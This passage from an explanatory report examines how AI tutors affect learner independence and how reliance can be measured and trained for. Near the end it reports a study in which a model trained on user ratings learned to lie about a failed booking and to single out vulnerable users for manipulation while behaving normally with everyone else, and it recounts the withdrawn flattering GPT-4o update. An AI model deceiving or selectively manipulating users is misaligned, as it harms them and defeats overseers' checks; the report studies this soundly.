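In another trial, business undergraduates in Brazil prepared a presentation about AI with or without ChatGPT, and Barcaui gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored lower. But they had also spent less time preparing, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8, which may explain part of the gap. Barcaui's abstract gives 120 participants, while Walker and colleagues list 85. If the other 35 missed the delayed test, the result leaves out nearly a third of the students.

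In the workplace experiment by Cruces and colleagues, by contrast, people who had used AI did no worse than the others once it was removed. The experiment asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to reply to an email from their boss about a business problem, using a report with a chart and a table. Half could use an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, everyone explained the cause of the problem and answered two questions about the report without the assistant. Among those with less formal education, access to AI raised the follow-up score by 0.171 standard deviations.

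Those questions tested whether people had understood the problem they had just worked on. Cruces and colleagues would have had to give them another business to analyse to find out whether they could diagnose a new problem. The researchers present the follow-up as a check on whether people had merely handed the task to the AI, rather than as a general test of skill. Roughly 13% of the control group also appear to have used AI against the rules, which would hide part of any effect. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that using a capable assistant always leaves people less able.

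*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the clearest favourable result for ordinary AI. Under supervision, 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it, using either off-the-shelf AI or traditional resources. On tests without AI, the AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. Walker and colleagues report that essays the students later wrote alone were better in style, clarity and relevance but no better overall. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations kept more of the gain than those who had used it to draft the essay, but because students chose how to use it, the difference may have other causes.

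Creative work needs its own measure, because average quality can hide a change in how varied the ideas are. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 college students generate ideas over several days, some with ChatGPT and some alone. The ChatGPT users' advantage disappeared when they worked without it, both at the end of the week and 30 days later, but their ideas stayed more alike than those of students who had worked alone. A D calculated from the quality of each student's work would have been about zero and missed this similarity.

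### Why the results disagree

Whether the tool withheld answers explains less about learners' later performance than the Turkish experiment suggests. In a trial that Walker and colleagues review, Cao and colleagues randomly assigned 199 American college students to two groups that received feedback from GPT-5. One group saw the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while the other received encouragement and hints before seeing the answer. The students who saw the answer immediately did better on the final test, although those who received hints felt more independent and reported more mental effort. Choosing between the two designs by how independent students felt would therefore have favored the one that led to lower test scores.

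The results of these experiments may differ because learners need to make an attempt before they see an answer. Cao's students received feedback on work they had submitted, while students with GPT Base could ask for a solution before trying. The proof-feedback tool at Carnegie Mellon, which was not associated with lower exam scores, also required an attempt. But when Singh and colleagues tested the idea with 97 graduate students, those who had to write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's did not score significantly higher on the final test. The idea is reasonable and a good tutor can easily follow it, but the evidence does not establish it as a rule.

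Walker and colleagues put more weight on students' purpose, finding that AI is more promising for understanding material than for producing work, although neither use reliably improves learning. This fits Contractor and Reyes, whose students knew they were there to learn, and Shen and Tamkin, who told people to finish quickly. But most trials randomise only access to AI, and a researcher who checks the chat logs after a bad result can nearly always find someone who was producing work. A fairer test would give everyone the same assistant, tell a random half that they will be examined without it, and compare how the two groups use it and how they score.

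Differences in study time are a simpler explanation for some of the losses. Barcaui's students finished their preparation in little more than half the time with ChatGPT, and spent the hours they saved on other things. Contractor and Reyes gave students a session of limited length, so students could use any time AI saved to learn more of the topic. In the Oreopoulos trial, reading the tutor's hints took time away from the American pupils' practice. An examiner who reports only scores will miss these differences. A school might be able to fix the problem by setting a fixed study period instead of a fixed assignment.

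The comparison groups also differ. OpenAI's control group had YouTube videos and a search engine but no teacher, so a gain over that group should not be averaged with a gain over a Harvard physics class.

Studies found both gains and losses on immediate and delayed tests. On immediate tests, Shen and Tamkin found a loss and Kestin found a gain. Contractor and Reyes found a gain after a week, and Barcaui found a loss after 45 days. Immediate tests may still overstate some of the gains. Walker and colleagues report that the gains that lasted were measured three days to one week later, and they conclude that the research does not yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term gains.

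The trials also gave mixed results on whether AI helps or harms weaker learners. In Argentina, people with less education kept part of their gain, while the more educated group's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In Sierra Leone, the stronger pupils gained more. Lehmann and colleagues found that access to ChatGPT in a university programming course widened the gap between students who knew more at the start and those who knew less. Among 770 Taiwanese high-school students learning Python, by contrast, beginners gained most when the system adapted the order of the problems to their behaviour.

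The last two findings are compatible if beginners lack the knowledge to direct the help. Someone who knows little programming can't easily tell which question to ask ChatGPT or whether its reply makes sense, and a system that chooses the next problem makes some of those decisions for her. Anand and Idan found some support for this among engineering undergraduates, whose gains from ChatGPT depended on their skill at prompting it and checking its output but not on their prior knowledge.

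### More able, or only no less able

The experiments with the fullest results sort as follows by the standard that their evidence supports.

| Experiment | Compared with | Test | Evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practice without AI | End of each session | Less able |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Practice without AI | End of each session | No less able |
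| Kestin and colleagues | Active-learning class | Immediately | More able |
| Eedi and LearnLM | Human tutors | Later topics | More able, with tutors checking |
| Study mode, microeconomics | Search and YouTube | Delay not reported | More able |
| Study mode, neuroscience | Search and YouTube | Delay not reported | Unclear |
| Proofs course | Later access to AI | Next midterm | Unclear |
| Shen and Tamkin | Coding without AI | Immediately | Less able |
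| Barcaui | Traditional study | After 45 days | Less able |
| Cruces and colleagues | Working without AI | Immediately | No less able on the same task |
| Contractor and Reyes | Traditional resources | Immediately and after a week | More able |

The smaller a company's trial, the more likely it is to produce a non-significant result, so a row marked "unclear" should not count as "no less able". Even for GPT Tutor, whether learners count as "no less able" depends on how large a loss a school would tolerate.

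Each "more able" result is relative to the alternative in the second column, and most concern material the AI had just taught. Kestin's students learned a physics topic from the tutor and then answered questions on it, and Contractor and Reyes's students did the same with a technical topic. This is real learning, but a student can learn ten topics well from a tutor, with each test favouring the tutor, and still be unable to start an eleventh without one.

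The Eedi trial comes closest to testing whether pupils could learn a new topic on their own, because it followed them to later topics. Their success there shows that earlier help carried over, but not that they could have learned the new topic from a book, since they met it on the same platform as part of their normal lessons. None of the studies in Walker and colleagues' tables is described as testing learners on an unfamiliar topic they had studied alone after a period with an AI tutor.

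Hardly any of the trials test whether learners can catch the AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin come closest. They tested debugging and code reading partly because programmers need those skills to check AI-written code, and their AI group fell furthest behind on the debugging questions. If this holds up in larger trials, heavy use of an assistant would weaken the ability people most need to use it safely.

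It is hard to predict what a test of how well pupils learn on their own would find. A tutor that explains fractions well gives a pupil more to build on when she starts the chapter on ratios, which should help her. But a pupil who has worked without a tutor has had more practice at getting stuck and working through it herself, as Shen and Tamkin's control group had with their errors. In most of these trials, researchers could have tested which effect is larger by adding an hour in which both groups studied a new chapter without AI or a teacher and then answered ten questions on it.

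## Measuring reliance while the tutor is in use

Few schools will take a tutor away from half their pupils for a term to test whether they are coming to rely on it, so schools have to look for signs of reliance during ordinary use. These signs are all indirect, and the standard for checking them is a withdrawal experiment. A sign is useful only if the pupils who show it do worse without the tutor.

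### What the logs can show

A tutor's logs usually contain every message and when the learner sent it. Total use is the easiest figure to extract from them, but it can be badly misleading. This invented example follows one pupil from September to December, with two versions of her December.

| | September | December, if she needs less help | December, if she gets easier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems attempted | 10 | 30 | 50 |
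| Requests per easy problem | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hard problems attempted | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Requests per hard problem | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total requests | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Requests per problem overall | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |

If a pupil asks for half as much help with each kind of problem but does three times as many problems, her total requests rise by half. A teacher who looked only at total use would worry about her even though she needs less help. If she is instead given easier work, her requests per problem might fall from 2 to 1.3 even though she needs as much help as before with problems of each difficulty. The examiner therefore has to compare help on problems of equal difficulty. The share of pupils who solve a problem on the first try without asking for help can be used to estimate its difficulty.

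Counting requests also treats a small hint and a full solution alike. A pupil who asks for five hints on 5/6 − 1/3 would look more reliant than one who types "answer?" once. Reporting the share of requests that ask for a full answer helps, but a pupil can also get a full answer by asking for one step at a time. A better measure is the share of steps that the tutor supplied. This problem has about four steps: finding the common denominator, rewriting 1/3 as 2/6, subtracting, and simplifying 3/6 to 1/2. If the tutor gave the pupil the first two, it supplied half the steps.

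Another sign of reliance is whether a learner tries a problem before asking for help. A learner who types 4/3 and asks what went wrong has given the tutor a mistake to work with, unlike one who just pastes in the problem. But the log will leave out attempts made on paper and include numbers typed at random in two seconds. Recording the time before a learner's first entry separates some guesses from real attempts.

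Learners should get less help as their skill grows, but they also get less when a tutor refuses more often. Suppose a pupil's average number of requests on hard problems drops from 3 to 1.5, while the share she solves drops from 80% to 50%. She needs at least as much help as before but is getting less. The examiner should count a fall in help as progress only if the pupil's success rate on equally difficult problems does not fall.

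Education researchers ran into these difficulties long before ChatGPT. The Cognitive Tutors, mathematics programs that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, gave hints in stages, and the last one nearly gave the answer. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found that many students clicked straight through to that last hint, a habit researchers called help abuse. Other students did not ask for help when they clearly needed it, so a low number of requests was not always a good sign.

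Ryan Baker and colleagues studied a broader habit they called "gaming the system". Students who do this get right answers by exploiting the software's hints and feedback, for example by entering one number after another until the program accepts one. In classrooms the researchers observed in the early 2000s, gaming was more strongly associated with poor learning than other ways of wasting time, such as chatting to a neighbour.

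Later work made the counts look less decisive. Baker's group found that some students who gamed the system learned as much as those who didn't. Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines found that students who paused for longer after seeing the answer tended to learn more, presumably because some of them were studying it as a worked example. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin found that some programmers did well on a quiz after asking for complete code and then working to understand it. When Ido Roll and colleagues built software that corrected students' use of hints, the students got better at asking for help but no better at geometry. A company could therefore improve this kind of indicator without helping its students learn more.

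A language-model tutor has no last hint to count, so somebody has to decide what each message was for. *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (2026), a university lecturer's preliminary analysis of a course tutor, classifies most of the students' messages as requests for assignment guidance or technical support, though some stretches of conversation are still unlabelled. The lecturer thought the submissions looked particularly strong that year but could not tell whether students had learned more, and asks, "Or did I build a fancy checklist?" The lecturer cannot answer that from message labels, because a student who asks for guidance on an assignment might want to understand it or only to finish it.

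The US non-profit Khan Academy comes closer to measuring independence with "next-item correctness", which records whether a student can solve the next problem alone after getting help from the AI (*The summer of the AI tutor*, a 2026 newsletter article). Khan Academy monitors this measure and the quality of students' cognitive engagement when it tests changes to its tutor, Khanmigo. For example, when staff shortened the time Khanmigo takes to check calculations, they watched both measures in case the faster replies taught less well.

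Next-item correctness is whether a pupil solves the next problem without help after receiving help on the last one. A school can check this after every request for help, all year, without taking the tutor away. However, the next problem comes within minutes and may closely resemble the last one, so a pupil can solve it by repeating the steps she has just seen. To interpret a success rate of, for example, 60% after a hint, the school also needs to know how many pupils would have solved the next problem after reading a worked example instead.

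Logs also leave out students who work elsewhere. According to *The summer of the AI tutor*, only 15% of students with access to Khanmigo use it regularly, and they may not resemble the rest. A student who can't get an answer out of a guided tutor may also paste the problem into another chatbot. Her recorded help per problem would then fall even though she had stopped thinking about the problems.

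### Planting wrong advice

A learner can ask for little help and still believe everything the tutor tells her. An examiner can test for this by having the tutor give some wrong advice and counting how often she accepts it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used this method in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

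The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. The 121 who had no assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 who had the assistant solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and only 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and accepted 92.7% of its correct advice and 79.8% of its wrong advice. Although about half of its advice was wrong, they were also more confident in their answers than people without the assistant, at 77 compared with 65 on a scale from 0 to 100.

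Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with handing over a limited task while staying in charge of the reasoning, as when someone uses a calculator.

The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. Its wrong advice was the answer people were already tempted to give, and people without an assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some who accepted the bad advice would therefore have given the same answer on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. People consulted the assistant on only about half of the puzzles, so if it made no difference when unopened, the fall was probably closer to 27 points on the puzzles where they used it.

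An acceptance rate for wrong advice is also easy to lower in a useless way. A pupil who rejects everything the tutor tells her will never accept an error, but she gains nothing from its good advice and is no better at telling the two apart. The examiner can guard against this by calculating:

discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

A pupil who accepts all advice, or rejects all of it, scores zero. A pupil who accepts 95% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice scores 70 points (95 minus 25). This scoring also removes much of the incentive to have a tutor lie to pupils until they grow suspicious, because general suspicion doesn't raise the score.

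By this measure, the people in the first experiment scored only 13 points. Shaw and Nave tried to raise the score in the third experiment, which had 450 online participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Without pay or feedback, participants accepted 87.6% of the right advice and 80.0% of the wrong advice, a gap of about 8 points. With both, they accepted 92.2% and 57.7%, a gap of about 35. That is a large improvement from a simple change, though participants still followed most of the wrong advice. Because the researchers introduced pay and feedback together, the result does not show which one helped. The difference matters to schools because feedback costs them less.

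Shaw and Nave's second experiment gives no firm evidence that hurrying makes people less careful. Participants given only 30 seconds per puzzle solved fewer puzzles and accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, 72.3% against 67.4%. Those with no time limit accepted wrong advice 74.6% of the time and right advice 80.3%. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. A clearer pattern across the experiments was that people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

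The study did not involve tutoring. Nobody was trying to learn anything, and the assistant was wrong about half the time, far more often than a fractions tutor should be. Shaw and Nave also say that deferring to a more reliable system can be sensible. The planted errors matter because they show whether a pupil would notice if a reliable tutor got worse.

A school that wants to run this test should plant errors only in topics the pupil has already handled alone. Otherwise, accepting an error may just show that she doesn't know the topic. The errors should also vary in difficulty, because "5/6 − 1/3 = 4/3" is easier to reject than a correct method with one slip near the end. It would also help to show some pupils the same wrong working on a worksheet, as another pupil's attempt. If they catch the error there but accept it from the tutor, the tutor's authority is probably the cause.

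Four planted errors in twenty pieces of advice are enough to compare classes, but accepting one more error changes a single pupil's rate by 25 percentage points. Planting errors is also an ethical problem, because the school is arranging for the tutor to mislead children. The school could tell everyone at the start of term that the tutor will occasionally make deliberate mistakes, and have it correct each one as soon as the pupil has responded. The warning may make pupils more careful than usual, so the results would somewhat understate how often they normally accept errors.

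A low discrimination score is evidence that the pupil relies on the tutor's word. She may have learned that habit from a tutor that was nearly always right and did not pressure her, so the score alone does not support a charge of manipulation.

### Comparing problems that are easy and hard to paste

Researchers can also learn about reliance by comparing problems on which a chatbot is easy to use with problems on which it is not. Rismanchian and colleagues did this with records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform. Students can paste its word problems into a chatbot but have to solve its graph problems on the screen. ALEKS did not add an AI tutor, so any new help came from outside the platform.

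The researchers looked at 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025. They averaged the time students spent on each topic in each quarter, then compared how much those averages had changed for word problems and for graph problems since ChatGPT's release. Anything that affected both types, such as a weaker intake of students or a faster website, would largely cancel out.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | Plausible range |
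|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

These estimates are cumulative over eleven quarters and come from a model in which the effect grows steadily. By the estimate for college students, a word problem that used to take ten minutes would now take a little over seven, while times on graph problems stayed about the same. Before ChatGPT, college and high-school students were getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems, so the earlier trend cannot explain the drop in time on word problems.

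Shorter times do not by themselves show that students have handed over their thinking, since a student might finish sooner because a chatbot explained the method well. On unsupervised placement tests, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, but on supervised tests it did not change. If students had simply become more efficient, they should have been faster under supervision too. Their odds of answering word problems correctly on supervised tests also fell by about 25% relative to graph problems.

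If 70% of students used to solve a word problem, a 25% fall in the odds would bring that to about 64%. The estimate is based on only 6,698 supervised answers, and its plausible range runs from 57% to just under 70%, so the loss could be serious or very small.

The placement tests also involved different students from the learning records, so Rismanchian and colleagues could not show that the students who hurried through practice were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. McGraw Hill has a commercial interest in reporting that some of its problem types resist chatbots, but also in not reporting that its students are learning less.

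A Chinese study found a similar fall in time and also linked it to exam results. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* reports that David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Wu Yanhui followed 27,000 pupils aged 12 to 18, about 80% of whom said they used AI. After six months, the users' homework scores had risen by 18%, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. In exams they scored 20% below classmates who did not use AI. The loss was concentrated among pupils who rushed their homework, and the exam scores of users who spent as long on it as non-users were little lower.

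A teacher could reasonably treat a sudden fall in homework time, combined with rising marks, as a reason to check what a pupil can do alone, but not as proof. Pupils chose whether to use AI and reported their own use, and those who rush may care less about the subject whether or not they have a chatbot.

The ALEKS comparison is also better suited to studying whole populations than to judging one tutor. It can't show why a particular pupil was quick, and it depends on some problems being hard to hand over to a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues expect which problems those are to change as AI systems get better at reading images and operating browsers. A school that copied their method would have to check regularly that a chatbot still couldn't do the graph problems.

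### Questionnaires and choices

In an experiment with Khanmigo Lite, University of Cambridge researchers asked students about their experience and also watched what they chose to do. Their study, *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), was about effort, perseverance, resilience and challenge-seeking. The students, aged 16 to 18, worked on unusually hard mathematics problems in two 20-minute rounds, with a human tutor, Khanmigo Lite or a search engine without AI features.

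News Anyway reports that by the end of the second round, students using the AI said they were pushing themselves significantly harder than those with a human tutor. On a five-point scale, perceived difficulty fell between rounds by 0.39 points with a human tutor, 0.16 with the AI and 0.15 with the search engine. Afterwards, 5.8% of students with a human tutor felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the AI group and 32% of the search group. Lianhe Zaobao's *研究：AI辅导解数学难题与减压 效果不及真人教师* reports 154 usable questionnaires. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent roughly 3, 10 and 16 students.

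The higher effort ratings do not necessarily mean that students were relying less on their tutor. Students who hand over their thinking should not feel that they are working hard, but a tutor that explains badly can also make learning feel like hard work, and effort ratings would not distinguish it from one that makes students think. Students with a human tutor also attempted the most questions while reporting less effort.

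The researchers then let students pick follow-up problems from a list that ran from easy to extremely challenging. Choices like this are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, because a student who claims to enjoy a challenge has to pick a hard problem. The kind of help students received made no difference to their choices, but their existing appetite for challenge did. Forty minutes is very little time to change such a habit, so the result is weak evidence that AI tutors don't affect it. A school could repeat the exercise every month and also record whether students choose to work on the problem with or without the tutor.

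Self-report has three weaknesses, and better wording can fix only some of them. The first is that people may not want to admit how they use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of students' academic writing, warns that answers may reflect what respondents feel able to disclose. An anonymous questionnaire might help.

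People may also misjudge what helped them, even when they answer anonymously. Hofman's *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning* describes a study in which more than 400 pupils at seven English secondary schools studied two history passages, one with a language model and the other with notes, either alone or combined with the model. Three days later they did better on the passage for which they had taken notes, yet many said the language model had been more helpful. Hofman suggests the pupils may have been partly right, because they had often asked about background that the test did not cover, such as Nelson Mandela's life, and the model may have taught them some of it.

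Finally, a learner may have no way of knowing how reliant she is. Someone who has not worked alone for a year can honestly say that she could if she had to. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they used an assistant that was wrong half the time, and a learner's confidence may be similarly misplaced.

Questionnaires remain the best way to learn some things that affect reliance. Only the pupil can explain that she asked for the whole solution because her bus was leaving, or that she used another chatbot at home. Her feelings about working alone also matter, because a tutor that left her capable but afraid of hard problems would have harmed her. A school should ask her about these things and use other evidence to judge what she can do.

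### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a five-part system for following learners over months. OpenAI developed it with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE initiative, after running a trial of study mode that measured exam scores.

Plain-language system instructions adjust how the model teaches. Classifiers search conversations, with identifying details removed, for "learning moments" and label features such as engagement and error correction. Learning quality graders score each moment on whether the learner met her goal and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles. Longitudinal graders track how a learner's conversations change over time, including her persistence and how she plans her studying. Finally, ChatGPT gives learners standard third-party tests before, during and after the period of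 use to measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory.

For the pupil learning fractions, a classifier might detect when she corrects 4/3 to 1/2, and a quality grader would judge whether the tutor had let her find the mistake herself. After three months, a longitudinal grader could compare how long she keeps trying with how long she tried at first. OpenAI also wants to track whether learners direct their own studies or follow the model's lead. These measures are much closer to learner independence than minutes of use, and few outsiders could collect such data at that scale.

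The suite's main limit is that most of it covers only conversations with ChatGPT. A learner who starts working through problems from a book will send fewer messages, and one who no longer needs help may send none. If the analysis follows only active users, the most independent learners will drop out of the data. The standard tests could measure these learners if they come back to take them. But a test that ChatGPT delivers is unassisted only if something stops the student from asking a chatbot for the answers, and the announcement describes no supervision.

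OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, since it sells the tutor and helped design the instruments used to evaluate it. Even without any dishonesty, the graders may reward the same idea of good teaching that the company's staff wrote into the tutor's instructions. A tutor that asks a question in every reply could score well with such a grader even if its pupils, like the students in the feedback experiment by Cao and colleagues, would have done better with an immediate answer and explanation.

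OpenAI has taken some steps that reduce the problem. It has university partners, uses tests it did not write, can include exam scores and classroom observations where partners provide them, and plans to publish the suite for others to use. But the partners are only partly independent, because they helped build the suite they are now studying. SCALE also publishes the review by Walker and colleagues, so a school that wants an outside opinion may have to look beyond Stanford.

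The largest test of the suite is in Estonia, where researchers are studying it with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. In its March announcement, OpenAI described this work as under way and gave no results. It also mentioned a randomised controlled trial to validate the suite.

The most useful result from Estonia would be a comparison between the graders' scores and supervised exams. If students whose persistence appears to rise in ChatGPT also persist longer in the exams, schools can place some trust in the graders. The researchers could strengthen the comparison by asking teachers with no connection to OpenAI to mark a random sample of the same conversations, and by deciding in advance which results would count against the product. A reported rise in "productive engagement" would establish much less, because the suite defines it by what happens in the conversations.

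### Comparing the measures

A school with little time could estimate reliance reasonably well by tracking how much help pupils use on problems of equal difficulty, planting a few errors in the tutor's answers, and giving one supervised test each term. The logs would show whether pupils need less help, and the planted errors would show whether they still check the tutor's answers. The test would show whether those results reflect real independence. Companies will often have more data, but they also use such figures to choose between versions of a tutor, and any of these figures can improve without learners becoming more independent.

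| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses | How a tutor could improve it without helping the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts before asking | Asking before thinking | Work on paper; random guesses | Demand an entry, however careless, before replying |
| Share of requests for full answers | Learners who want only the answer | Solutions collected one step at a time | Split every solution into small hints |
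| Help per problem at equal difficulty | A falling need for help | Help from other chatbots | Refuse more often |
| Next-item correctness | Whether help carries over to the next problem | Forgetting; unfamiliar problems | Follow each problem with a near copy |
| Discrimination between right and wrong advice | Accepting or rejecting advice without judging it | Ability to start a problem alone | Make the planted errors obvious |
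| Time on problems that are easy to paste | Use of outside chatbots in a large group | Which learners relied on one, and why | Make learners wait before they can submit |
| Questionnaires | Feelings, motives and use of other tools | Reliance that learners hide or do not notice | Keep telling learners how independent they are |
| Choice of harder problems | Willingness to take on a challenge | Whether the learner can solve them | Give points for choosing hard problems |
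| Graders that score conversations | Changes in how a learner works with the tutor | Learners who work elsewhere or stop using it | Imitate the teaching style that the graders reward |

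## Choosing a training goal: usage, approval or learning

Companies can use measures of help, persistence and success to train a tutor as well as to monitor it. Training then shifts the tutor's behaviour towards whatever raises the chosen measure. The main candidates for this training goal are usage, approval and learning, and each rewards different behaviour.

### How training changes a tutor

Suppose a learner writes that 5/6 − 1/3 is 4/3. A language model's reply can vary. In ten attempts, it might give the correct answer six times, ask about common denominators once, and write something else three times. Training changes those proportions. A program has the model produce several replies to the same message and scores each one. It then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely.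 If questions score well, then after thousands of repetitions on other problems the tutor may ask about denominators most of the time.

This is a form of reinforcement learning. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole conversations. The program runs eight conversations about each problem, scores each one at the end and compares that score with the average of the eight. An above-average score makes everything the tutor wrote in that conversation a little more likely, including sentences that contributed nothing.

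Designers do not have to specify how an AI tutor should teach, because training reinforces any habit that raises the tutor's score, whether or not they wanted it. Habits that do not affect the score may remain. If the tutor is scored at the end of each conversation, training also cannot reward help whose benefit appears a month later.

The choice of goal also matters for tutors that only follow instructions, because a company can keep whichever set of instructions scores better on that goal.

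### Usage

Usage is the easiest goal to score because the company already records it. For example, a learner might master fractions in two months with one version of a tutor and cancel her subscription. With another version, she might get through the same homework without ever learning to start a problem alone, and stay for nine months. A company that keeps whichever version people use longer will keep the second. It will then have selected for reliance, although perhaps nobody there wanted reliant learners and the tutor has not manipulated anyone. Telling the learner that she cannot trust her own instincts would also increase usage, so a usage goal can reward manipulation too.

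Education companies can fairly reply that learners also come back because they are learning, and that a tutor can't teach people who don't use it. Low use is a problem for these companies. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language-model tutors, cites a study by Oreopoulos and Low in which long-term access to Khanmigo did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring conversations.

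Some evidence for the reply comes from the Python trial with 770 high-school students in Taipei, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave all the students the same chatbot for five months and randomly assigned them practice problems in either a fixed order or one adapted to their progress. On a written exam with no digital devices, the adapted group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (plausible range about 0.02 to 0.28). Nearly all of this gain was associated with extra time on the platform. In the researchers' statistical breakdown, the part linked to time was 0.185 standard deviations, and the rest was close to zero.

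This supports the companies less than it seems to. Students had to finish set homework to earn a certificate, and both groups completed almost the same number of problems, so the extra time came from working longer on each problem, not from coming back after the work was done. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups either. Chung and colleagues do not claim that the extra time caused the gain, because the study did not randomly assign how long students worked.

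The Taipei system chose each problem for its expected effect on the student's mastery, not to increase time in use, and the extra minutes were a by-product. A system rewarded for time in use could increase it by setting confusing problems. The training methods that Adak and colleagues review score teaching quality or students' answers instead of time in use, so they provide no direct evidence of how a usage goal affects a tutor. The case against a usage goal rests on the incentive to prolong use, which is clear enough to make usage a poor choice.

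A company could remove much of the incentive by changing how it counts departures. It could test a sample of the people who left and count as a success anyone who could now solve unfamiliar fraction problems alone. The learner who cancelled after two months would then count in the first version's favour. Former subscribers have little reason to take a test, so this is easier for a school, whose pupils are still there after they stop using the tutor.

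### Approval

Approval looks closer to the learner's interests than usage, because she can mark down a tutor that wastes her time, but help that makes her work can also feel like a waste of time. In a 2019 study of introductory physics classes at Harvard, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students to a polished lecture or an active-learning class on the same material. The active-learning students did better on a test afterwards but felt they had learned less.

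Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, found something similar with AI tutors in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. One tutor, the Socratic one, answered requests with open questions instead of solutions. The other made students improve the wording of their requests and then answered them. Students judged the Socratic tutor less efficient, and in the first of three lab sessions those using it did 0.8 standard deviations worse on the programming tasks. Learning did not differ between the groups in the first two sessions, but in the third the Socratic group improved by 0.72 standard deviations more between a test at the start and a test at the end.

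If the course had trained its tutor on students' ratings, or on how much of the first lab they finished, training would probably have removed the tutor's questions before any benefit appeared. The benefit is uncertain, though. The Socratic group started the third session 0.52 standard deviations behind, so it finished only about 0.20 ahead, and a group that starts low by chance tends to catch up somewhat anyway. Only 66 of the 172 enrolled students took part in that session.

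The students' later behavior is more relevant to their independence. In a three-week project, 52 of them used a chatbot without restrictions, and those who had used the Socratic tutor were more likely to ask the chatbot for explanations. This suggests the tutor still affected how they worked after they had moved to a different tool.

Learners' feelings can also mislead in the other direction, as in the feedback experiment by Cao and colleagues, where hints made students feel more independent. A company might get higher and more accurate ratings by asking for them after an exam, when learners know what they can do without the tutor. Ratings collected in the chat are much cheaper, though, and there are far more of them to train on.

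In the worst case, a tutor trained on approval learns to manipulate the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. Honest reports of the error brought bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Before this training, the model had almost always behaved well, and the change took only a few rounds.

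In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist. Some gave good ratings when it encouraged their harmful impulses, and the researchers gave these users background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage those impulses, while giving everybody else ordinary advice.

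That result suggests that checking a tutor by reading a few transcripts could miss manipulation. If 2% of pupils receive different treatment, a random sample of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of including none of those pupils. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem too. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

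The study shows what training for approval can cause, but not how often this happens. The users were simulated, the researchers picked settings where they expected problems, and none of the settings involved teaching. Learners are also more likely to approve of milder faults, such as a tutor telling them that a weak essay is good. But the 2% result suggests a specific danger for tutors. A learner who already relies heavily on the tutor might approve when it discourages her from working alone, and the tutor could learn to do this with her while teaching the rest of the class properly.

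A milder version of the problem has since occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the update had made it too flattering. The company later said that one of the changes that weakened its safeguards against flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody showed that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

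### Learning

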